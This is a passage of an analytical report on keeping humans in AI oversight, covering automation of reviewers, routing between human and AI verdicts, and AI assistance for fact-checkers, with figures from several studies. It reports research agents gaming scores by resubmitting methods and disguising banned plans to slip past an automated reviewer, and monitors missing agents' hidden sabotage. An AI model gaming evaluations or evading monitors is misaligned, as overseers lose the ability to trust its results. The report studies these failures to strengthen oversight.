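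A commenter on Forethought's newsletter with experience of scenario planning wrote that its main value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room and having them think about the future for a while. An official who receives a finished analysis skips this, and may become worse at imagining futures that the software missed. The loss would be smaller if officials challenged the system's analysis and changed its assumptions.

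Even a popular tool could mislead its users. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, for example because developers trained them on users' approval. It also warns that an early, mediocre tool might win people's trust and then recommend itself over better ones.

### Why companies may prefer to replace people

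Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that too much effort goes into making machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine that imitates them can substitute for them, but they remain indispensable when a machine lets them do something new. The trap is that people who lose their economic power also lose the political power they would need to change course.

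Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, businesses and governments have excessive incentives to pursue automation, though he doesn't object to it in principle. One reason is tax, which he illustrates with two firms that each make a billion dollars in profit with AI, one employing a thousand people and the other nobody. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll and income tax, so the total tax is higher when people are employed. He also points out that imitating human work can achieve little by itself. If the ancient Greeks had automated every task they knew, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery but no modern medicine.

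His subject is the economy, but developers of AI checkers face a similar choice. If they measure success by how often the checker agrees with human raters, they will build a substitute for the raters. If they measure how many more errors raters find with the checker's help, they have a reason to build something that adds to what raters can do. The first measurement is cheaper because it can reuse old ratings, while the second needs a new experiment with people each time the checker changes.

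In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about bargaining power from workers to whole societies. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies need workers and customers. If AI can do these people's work, institutions can keep functioning with less reason to serve them, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and are often less responsive to them. The effects could also reinforce each other if companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence the rules on replacing them.

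Institutions spend heavily on pensioners and children, who do no paid work, but this may be a weaker counterexample than it seems, because pensioners vote and children have parents who work. The argument depends on whether voting and legal rights would remain effective if hardly anyone's work mattered. No society has tried this, and the oil states are imperfect evidence because many had weak democratic institutions before they had oil.

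If Kulveit and colleagues are right, replacing human checkers has a drawback that no accuracy score can measure. An organisation that relies on people to carry out its decisions needs enough of them to cooperate. An engineer can refuse to sign off a release, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing one reviewer hardly weakens this check, so each replacement can look sensible by itself even though together they remove most of the people who could refuse.

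### The case for replacement

Replacing people with AI could make verdicts more accurate, cheaper and faster. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was already right more often than their individual raters. The pressure to cut cost and save time also grows as AI takes over other parts of research. Forethought says that relying on human judgement, whether for training data or for design decisions, "becomes disproportionately more expensive as R&D becomes more automated".

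Suppose a project spends $100,000 on research and $10,000 on human ratings, so the ratings are 9% of the cost. If AI cuts the research bill to $1,000, the same ratings make up 91%. Similarly, if research took nine weeks and rating took one, and AI shortens the research to an afternoon, rating takes up almost the whole schedule. Any manager who wants to save more money or time then has to look for savings in the ratings. But faster research can also make good ratings worth paying for, because the faster a system can improve, the more damage a wrong measure of improvement can do.

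The strongest recent evidence for replacement comes from AI safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour per attempt and shared their results.

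Each behaviour had three to five tests. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes half of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one further test hidden from the agents. The top-ranked methods beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten behaviours.

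For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas, and produced 30 covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding training chips, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

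But Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers each submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents revised constantly. The scoring made this matter more, because an idea that helped greatly on two tests but slightly hurt a third got zero. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea got above zero while passing the check on general ability. The agents' figure is also exaggerated, because it is the best of about 150 scored attempts and some attempts score well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better too, with more time and resources.

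The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a banned plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the count leaves out any cheating that this model can't recognise.

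Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and someone who has already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer, but these graders knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

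These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between the studies has more to do with the task than with the model. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, get a score and try again, because other researchers had already defined deception and flattery and built tests for them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to work out for themselves what would count as progress. This suggests that, in oversight, AI will replace people soonest on failures people already know how to measure. As Chen and colleagues point out, an agent has no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test.

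### Setting aims and judging results

A common compromise is for AI to do the work while people decide what it should achieve and whether it has succeeded. Chen and colleagues propose a version in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, likewise argue that people should move towards specifying and verifying work. They say experiments suggest this shift, but it is barely visible in the labour market. One study they cite followed 25,000 Danish workers for two years after AI chatbots arrived and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

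Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting preferences, or knowing what you want, from the competence to verify, or being able to tell whether you got it. People conflate the two under the word "judgement". Relying on AI may weaken the skill of verifying, but it doesn't obviously damage the ability to want things.

Setting aims may be a less secure role for people than it sounds, because an aim is only useful if it is specific. Someone who asks for a model that never deceives has to decide whether it may play a villain in a story or keep a surprise party secret. A person who no longer follows the work will leave more of these decisions to the AI, and may not notice that there was anything to decide. Which decisions count as aims rather than methods also changes. Choosing a direction for research sounds like setting an aim, but when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and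 let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, the two groups performed about equally well. Agents in both groups had read the same earlier research, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless. People still chose which behaviours to fix and how to measure them.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows how fast this division of work can change. Users write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) explains that X displays only notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. In 2025 X began to let automated accounts submit notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that AI wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026. It also found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of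 all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

So far this fits the compromise well, because machines write the notes and people judge them, but the judging could be automated too. Forethought proposes AI that predicts which notes readers will find helpful, so that a note can appear before many people have rated it. Real ratings would later check the prediction. Elicit's chief executive mentions automating both the writing and the voting, so that every post could have a note. Either change would get corrections to readers sooner. But people would then rate only a sample of notes, to keep the predictor accurate, and whoever runs the system would decide how large a sample to pay for.

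People still decide which notes appear on X mainly because X's rules give them the decision, whether or not they are better at it than a machine. Such a rule can keep the compromise stable as long as someone has the power and the motive to defend it. Where only custom keeps people in that role, each new saving gives managers another reason to automate the judging too. The worry about disempowerment matters most for whether such rules last, because the people who would defend them lose influence as organisations need them less.

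### Whether there is enough time

Even if augmentation works, it could arrive too late. Elicit's chief executive describes a picture that he thinks many people share, in which AI reaches human level, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent perhaps 6 to 12 months later. In that time, a government can't design a forecasting system, test it and learn when to trust it while also making the decisions that the system should inform. He concludes that people need to be well on their way to using the tools before AI automates research, and suggests that helping people adopt them may matter more than building them.

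One argument for waiting is that if AI will soon do research and engineering, it can build better versions of these tools in days, and much of today's work will be wasted. Forethought partly accepts this and advises against building anything that more computing power or commercial investment will soon improve anyway. But it recommends collecting human judgements now, for example about what wise decisions look like, because gathering them takes time however quickly AI works. Building a track record also takes time. A forecasting service that started asking one-year questions in 2026 could have two full rounds of results to show a sceptical minister by 2029, when even a much more capable new service would have none.

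A slower pace of AI development would give all of this more time. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its statement of March 2026 describes a choice between replacing people in ever more roles and building trustworthy AI that amplifies what they can do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. His proposal would manage the pace of development rather than ban work on superintelligence.

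Slowing down wouldn't produce better judgement by itself. Companies could spend an extra two years replacing reviewers with the models they already have, and the incentives Brynjolfsson describes would push them to. The proposals also need good human judgement to work. Before the institute's ban could be lifted, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence is safe to build, probably using evidence that AI systems had helped to produce. If they can't tell sound evidence from evidence that is merely persuasive, they might agree too early or never agree.

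## Combining human and machine judgements case by case

A company that checks an AI model's output can let an AI checker judge most cases and use people's answers for the rest. Deciding case by case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's is called routing. If two checkers make different mistakes, good routing between them could in principle be more accurate than either alone, even when one is clearly better overall. Routing well is difficult because the router has to choose between two answers without knowing which is right.

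### How much there is to gain

Shi and colleagues put 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety to both people and AI models. Some asked whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The people were 416 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. The most common answer among three raters counted as the answer of a human committee. Out of every 1,000 questions, the committees and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as follows:

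| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Humans wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

The opportunity, O, is the 12.7% of questions that only the humans got right, and the risk, R, is the 15.5% that only the AI got right. A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either side had one, so it would fail only on the 220 questions that both got wrong and score 78.0%.

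The gain from perfect routing follows from the table. If B is the share of cases that both get right, then:

- AI accuracy = B + R
- Human accuracy = B + O
- Accuracy with perfect routing = B + O + R

The better of the two sources scores B plus the larger of O and R. Perfect routing scores B + O + R, so its gain over the better source is the smaller of O and R. For these questions, the AI was the better source, and perfect routing gains 12.7 points over it.

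Combining human and machine judgements should give better results than the stronger of the two alone, not just the weaker. In Shi and colleagues' study, the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 7.9% on one set of factual questions. One router raised this to 80.4%, which was no better than people had done alone.

A real router catches only part of the opportunity and walks into part of the risk. Suppose it picks the human on a fraction *t* of the cases where only the human is right, and on a fraction *f* of the cases where only the AI is right. On all other cases the choice makes no difference. Compared with using the AI for everything, accuracy changes by:

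tO − fR

A router that chose by coin toss would have *t* and *f* both at 50% and would lower accuracy by 1.4 points. A router that picked the human in 60% of the first kind of case and 40% of the second would raise accuracy by 1.4 points (0.6 × 12.7 − 0.4 × 15.5).

To beat the AI, the router needs *t*/*f* to exceed R/O. With these figures, R/O is only 1.22, but it rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate relative to people. Suppose people are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 95% of the time, O is 4% and R is 19%, so the router has to be almost five times as likely to pick the human when only the human is right as when only the AI is. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is about 25.

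Shared errors reduce the opportunity further. If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347), but both were wrong on 22%. Without those nine extra points, O would have been 21.7% and perfect routing would have scored 87%.

Even so, people's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). On the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, perfect routing would have scored 74.9% between the two models and 79.1% between Sonnet and the human committees. The committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall but corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. The choice of a second checker should therefore depend on which errors it corrects as well as how often it is right.

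### Routing by confidence

The usual way to guess which answer is right is to ask how sure the AI is. A fact-checking company could set this up as follows:

1. The AI judges each statement many times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. (The company could instead ask the AI to state its confidence.)
2. Using statements whose truth it already knows, the company checks how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and rescales the numbers to match.
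3. It collects people's answers to the same statements, tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest combined accuracy.
4. For each new statement, it uses the AI's verdict if the confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise asks people.

The rule can also use the person's confidence. Xu and colleagues compared four rules, which the table applies to three invented cases. The threshold for the AI is 62% throughout. The rule with two thresholds also requires the person to be more than 60% confident.

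| Use the person's answer if ... | AI 58%, person 50% | AI 58%, person 59% | AI 80%, person 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the AI is below its threshold | Person | Person | AI |
| the person is more confident than the AI | AI | Person | Person |
| both of these hold | AI | Person | AI |
| the AI is below its threshold and the person above theirs | AI | AI | AI |

The rules also differ in how much human work they save. A rule that only compares confidence requires a person to answer every question, so it saves none. The others require people only where the AI falls below its threshold.

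An AI's low confidence is a sign that its answer may be wrong, but a person's answer may be no better. Machine-learning researchers have tried to address this with learning to defer, in which a system learns from past cases when to answer and when to leave the case to a person. Ideally, it learns where people do better than the AI, which may not be where the AI is least sure. Jain and colleagues object that standard methods treat the person's ability as fixed, although it changes with practice and the help the person gets.

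Shi and colleagues trained a router to send each question either to people or to Qwen, based on Qwen's internal state after the question but before any answer. They trained it on 794 questions for which they knew whether the people and Qwen had been right. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people, and got only 13 more right than if it had sent them all. Its best result was on a set of 238 reasoning questions, where it got 105 right, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for the people. This gain came mostly from sending questions about pronouns and cartoon captions to people and most logic puzzles to Qwen. Within each type of question, the router did no better than always using whichever was more accurate on that type.

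### A gain in fact-checking

The evidence before these studies was discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled the results of earlier experiments. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, human-AI teams often did worse than one of their members alone, and it was harder for people to add anything when the AI was more accurate than they were. Much of the research in this field had used narrow tasks, such as predicting reoffending or classifying images, that are very different from checking a chatbot.

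Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, then showed that combining people's verdicts with those of a stronger AI could improve accuracy on a realistic task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users, and treated labels from high-quality raters as the truth. They had 475 people from Prolific check the sentences, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI fact-checker. Using the majority verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict everywhere else, raised accuracy to 89.3%. A gain that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012).

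The gain came entirely from 280 sentences, about 15% of the total:

- The AI was right about 60.5% of them, or 169 sentences.
- The human majority was right about 71.3%, or 200 sentences.
- The extra 30 or so right verdicts, divided by 1,918, come to 1.6 points.

By subtraction, the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the human majority on about 82%. Routing was necessary because using people on those sentences too would have lost far more correct answers than they gained on the 280.

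The improvement took roughly 61 hours of human work (5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences, at about 25 ratings an hour), or about two hours for each extra correct verdict. That may be worthwhile for a test set that a developer will use for years, but not for checking every answer a chatbot gives. Still, having people check all 1,918 sentences would have taken almost seven times as long and produced worse results than the AI alone.

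Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably inflates the result. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold. When they repeated the experiment with raters who had more practice, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This suggests that the gain is stable across groups of raters, but it doesn't show that the gain would carry over to new material, because both experiments used the same sentences.

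### Weaker results on a wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain would carry over to other kinds of question. They used graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles, factual questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the human participants again came from Prolific. They fitted the routing rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the problem with Jain and colleagues' threshold.

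The AI scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The best combination beat the AI by about four questions, three of them from a single set of factual questions. The study was far too small to establish a difference of this size. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting one.

The routers' results were disappointing largely because people were so much less accurate than the AI. Only the human was right on 8.9% of questions (O). Because people were 19 points less accurate overall, only the AI must have been right on about 28% (R). To improve on the AI alone, a router therefore had to be more than three times as likely to pick the human when only the human was right as when only the AI was. The rules that Xu and colleagues fitted left between 93% and 99% of questions to the AI. Perfect routing would have scored about 78%, which is more than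 the routers achieved.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people and AI were almost equally accurate, which should have made routing easier. The researchers tried 260 configurations, each combining a set of questions, a way of measuring confidence, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. In half of the configurations, the people had seen AI help before answering. For each configuration, the researchers used whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, the combinations averaged 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

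That comparison is also strict because people can be the better source on one set of questions and the AI on another, and a company might not know in advance which to use. When all the test questions were pooled, choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of unassisted people by simply comparing their confidence scored 67.9%, while Sonnet alone scored 67.0% and people alone 64.6%. The gain is probably real, but it is less than a tenth of the gain from perfect routing.

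The results for Gemini allow estimates of *t* and *f* for a real router. People could have corrected 418 of Gemini's errors on the test questions. The router that compared confidence corrected 86 of them, so *t* was about 21%. It raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, or about 28 questions, so it also replaced nearly 60 right answers with wrong ones, which puts *f* at about 14%. A more elaborate router, which used both sides' confidence to predict whether each was right, chose Gemini's answer every time and so corrected none of the 418 errors.

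Routing worked best on factual questions in all three studies. On one set of these questions, Shi and colleagues' best combination of Sonnet and people scored 86.2%, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone and 80.4% for people alone. The gain was smaller with Gemini, which scored 89.2% alone and only 0.4 points more with people added. A company using Sonnet could therefore have gained more on these questions by switching to Gemini than by hiring raters.

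### Why routers miss the errors that people could correct

A router that relies on the AI's confidence can't help when the AI is confidently wrong, because it never sends those cases to a person. When Shi and colleagues tested questions about household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five to dozens of unsafe requests, while all three human raters said that the robot should refuse. Both sides therefore had the highest possible confidence, and because the router broke ties in favour of the AI, it missed 39 corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini. Changing the tie-break would recover them, but it would also send people the cases where the AI was unanimous and right.

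This problem was worst on the sets concerning unsafe robot tasks, deception and hidden sabotage, where oversight arguably matters most. Shi and colleagues compared three routers, one based on agreement between the AI's answers and two based on the question itself. Across those sets, all three routers missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other five sets.

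Better calibration doesn't necessarily solve this. Routing depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling confidence mostly leaves the order of the answers unchanged. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of the AI's confidence, including rescaled versions, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. In one case, rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.255 to 0.052 but left the AUROC at 0.514, so the scores still didn't help identify which verdicts to check.

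Some of those confident errors may be correct judgements marked wrong because of bad labels. Xu and colleagues blame the result mainly on SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary office task and may secretly pursue a harmful one. They labelled a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task. An agent that tried to steal data and failed therefore counted as innocent, and an AI checker that called it suspicious was marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used transcripts from the same source, found one mislabelled in this way. Better labels might make the AI's confidence look more informative.

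An AI's confidence can also be informative and still not help, if people struggle with the same questions as the AI. Jain and colleagues' raters overtook the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, because their accuracy fell much less there than the AI's did. Xu and colleagues looked at 122 test questions on which their AI was least confident. Its accuracy fell from its usual 68.9% to 37.7% on these questions, so its confidence was informative. But people's accuracy also fell, from 49.9% to 35.2%, which left them slightly less accurate than the AI.

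Another possibility is to route by the content of the question. Xu and colleagues read the cases on which people and AI disagreed and found that people did better on facts that took a single search to find, while the AI did better when it had to chain several facts together. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed attempts to coax personal details out of the user, and the AI noticed suspicious links and code. It seemed that a router could learn to send each kind of case to the side that judged it better.

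Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini and had it choose between people and AI after reading each question. Its choices scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about deception, they scored around five points higher than the AI, but using people for all of those questions would have been better still. The model also applied the rules inconsistently. When Shi and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions, it changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, because it described the same puzzles as mechanical work in one version and formal reasoning in the other.

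The form of the AI's answer may be a better clue than the topic to whether the person or the AI is right. One set of questions asked which of four claims about a culture were true. When Sonnet marked several claims as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it marked only one, Sonnet was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. A router could use this pattern without measuring confidence. However, 93% of these questions had exactly one true claim, so the pattern may only reflect how this test was written. A developer who knew that could tell the model instead of paying people to correct it.

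Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of error that don't appear in its answers. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on for Qwen that used the question, the model's reasoning and its answer to predict whether the answer was right. On two sets of deception questions from the earlier study, it reached an average AUROC of 0.73 using only one answer, compared with 0.62 for agreement between five answers. This is some evidence that a model's confident errors are detectable, but routers that used such signals didn't consistently beat the better single source. Most outside overseers couldn't use this method on the strongest models, because the companies that own those models don't share their internals.

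### Experts, stronger models and unequal errors

The people in all three studies were crowd workers, and experts might have done much better. Xu and colleagues' raters scored 44.3% on the graduate-level science questions. A chemist or physicist could have corrected the AI more often on these, and a router would have lost less accuracy by sending them questions. Ordinary raters can also improve, as they did in Jain and colleagues' repeat experiment, where individual raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. A company that wants to know whether adding human judgement would improve on its AI alone should therefore test the people it would employ.

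Stronger models, though, would leave less room for a router to improve on the AI's score. GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were all well behind the most capable models by October 2026. Shi and colleagues rejected one set of questions, about finding hidden backdoors in code, as too easy for AI. The model they used for screening scored 95.8% on it. Even a perfect router could have added no more than 4.2 points, and a router that made a few mistakes could easily have scored lower than the model alone.

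Errors in the answer keys also make the opportunity hard to measure. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the labels in each set to be correct. If nearly 10% of the labels in some sets were wrong, a fair part of the 12.7% could be cases where the AI was right and both the people and the label were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong label turns a case of risk into one of opportunity, or the reverse. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faulty labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

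Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong in oversight. A robot that refuses to slice a potato is a nuisance, but one that starts a fire could kill someone. If *v* is the harm from missing an error and *w* is the harm from overriding a right answer, the value of a router is *v*tO − *w*fR. A router that lowers accuracy can still be worth using if *v* is much larger than *w*.

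When accepting an unsafe task is worse than refusing a safe one, it may be better to let the robot act only if both the person and the AI approve, rather than choosing between their answers. Among the robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people refused 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones that Sonnet would have accepted. Requiring both to approve would have stopped the 48 unsafe tasks but also blocked the 15 safe ones, with no need to measure anyone's confidence. But people would have to check every task that the AI accepts, which is the work that routing was supposed to save.

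## AI assistance for the people who do the checking

A company that sends its hard cases to human checkers can also try to assist them by showing them material produced by an AI before they decide. But routing selects the cases on which the AI is least reliable. On the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues routed to people, the AI was right less often than the human majority. Useful assistance would therefore have to convey what the AI had found without its mistakes.

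### What the checker sees

Suppose a chatbot has written that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Jain and colleagues give a sample of how their assistant, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, handles a sentence like this:

1. It splits the sentence into two claims: strawberries contain vitamin C, and the amount is a significant part of what a person needs in a day.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
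3. It picks out word-for-word quotations. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, another gives 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries, and a third gives a range of 5 to 50 mg.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, here "accurate" with 95% confidence.

The sample explanation uses the 58.8 mg figure and leaves out the range. The verdict is probably still right, but a checker who reads only the explanation won't learn that 100 grams of some strawberries provide just an eighth of the daily need.

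A developer can show checkers all of this output, show them part of it, or use the AI in a different way:

| Form of assistance | What the checker sees | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence only | Search results and quotations | The AI may have missed the source that matters |
| Reasoning | An explanation of what the evidence shows | A fluent explanation can hide a gap in the evidence |
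| Verdict with confidence | "Accurate, 95%" | The checker may simply copy it |
| Candidate answers | Two or three possible answers, each with a short explanation | All of them may be wrong, or the checker may settle on a wrong one |
| Subtasks | Smaller questions, some with answers filled in | The smaller questions may leave out the one that matters |
| Critique | A list of faults in the work | The AI may invent faults or miss serious ones |
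| Debate | Two AIs arguing for opposite answers | The wrong side may argue better |

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared several of these forms by dividing paid raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw a debate. The researchers warned the assisted groups that the AI could be wrong. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences for three of the groups.

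| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only the 67.3% in its statistical appendix fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

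Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, because the raters would have judged the sentences the AI got wrong more accurately without help. Seeing only the AI's evidence raised their accuracy by eight points when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can find good sources and then draw the wrong conclusion from them, while a rater who sees only the sources may still draw the right one.

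Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered, since raters who saw only the raw search results scored 68.7%, about the same as those without help, and took longer over each sentence than any other group. Showing a verdict caused significant over-reliance only when it came with a confidence score. But the evidence that adding the score did harm was weak (p = 0.042), so the two displays may not differ.

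The overall benefit of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, and only evidence produced a significant improvement (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach that level by chance about 19% of the time. Evidence also wasn't significantly better than most of the other forms. The harm from showing reasoning together with verdicts is better established (p < 0.001).

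### Practice can remove the benefit

Jain and colleagues then combined evidence with routing by collecting more ratings from 264 people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority verdict of these raters was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, or about 237 of 280, while the AI was right on 169. Using the raters' verdicts on the hard sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people judged the hard sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone.

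Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could return for this one. In a later wave, raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the hard sentences without help, slightly more than the earlier raters had scored with evidence. Showing these practised raters the evidence made no significant difference. Showing them the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

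The same pattern appeared after routing. The practised raters' majority verdicts brought overall accuracy to 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. All three were better than the AI alone, so the company would still have gained from employing people. But the assistant would have barely improved accuracy by showing raters evidence, and would have reduced it by showing them the full output.

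Perhaps practised raters had learnt to find good sources themselves, so the AI's output gave them nothing new except its conclusions. Whatever the reason, a test of assistance on new raters is weak evidence of how it will affect them a few months later. A company that uses an assistant would need to leave some cases unassisted and compare the results from time to time.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), which suggests that they tried harder. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters who didn't. With the bonus, the advantage of raters who saw evidence over unassisted raters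 shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

### Several candidate answers

An assistant can also show more than one answer, so that the checker has to choose. Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini thought most likely, each with a short explanation. They tested this on 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. With majority voting, the increase was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

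About two thirds of the overall improvement came from questions that the AI had already answered correctly. On those 46 questions, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement on the first group is of little use to an overseer, who could have got the same right answers from the AI alone.

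People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected both. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. On average, though, people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help, so the figures don't show over-reliance in the sense of advice making people less accurate.

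Xu and colleagues went through all the low-confidence questions and found 15 on which both suggestions were wrong and most assisted people were wrong too, although most unassisted people had been right. Some of these questions needed tedious work, such as evaluating a long logical expression, which people could skip by accepting a suggested answer. Others were about what people find funny, which people may judge better than a model does. On 24 other questions, a correct suggestion helped most people get the right answer. These often involved a long story, and people with a suggestion knew what to look for in it.

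Shi and colleagues tried to make people defer less to the model. They showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. Raters still rarely found the right answer when the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right. In those cases, among raters who chose from the list, 11% picked the correct candidate on a set of questions about deception, and 16% did on a set about which of two replies a person had preferred.

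The raters did worse than they would have by choosing at random between two or three candidates. They couldn't see which answer was the model's first choice, so they weren't simply copying it. Whatever led the model to the wrong answer may also have made that answer plausible to the raters, or the model may have written a more convincing explanation for it. Either way, adding the right answer to a list doesn't help much if checkers can't recognise it.

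### Dividing the question into parts

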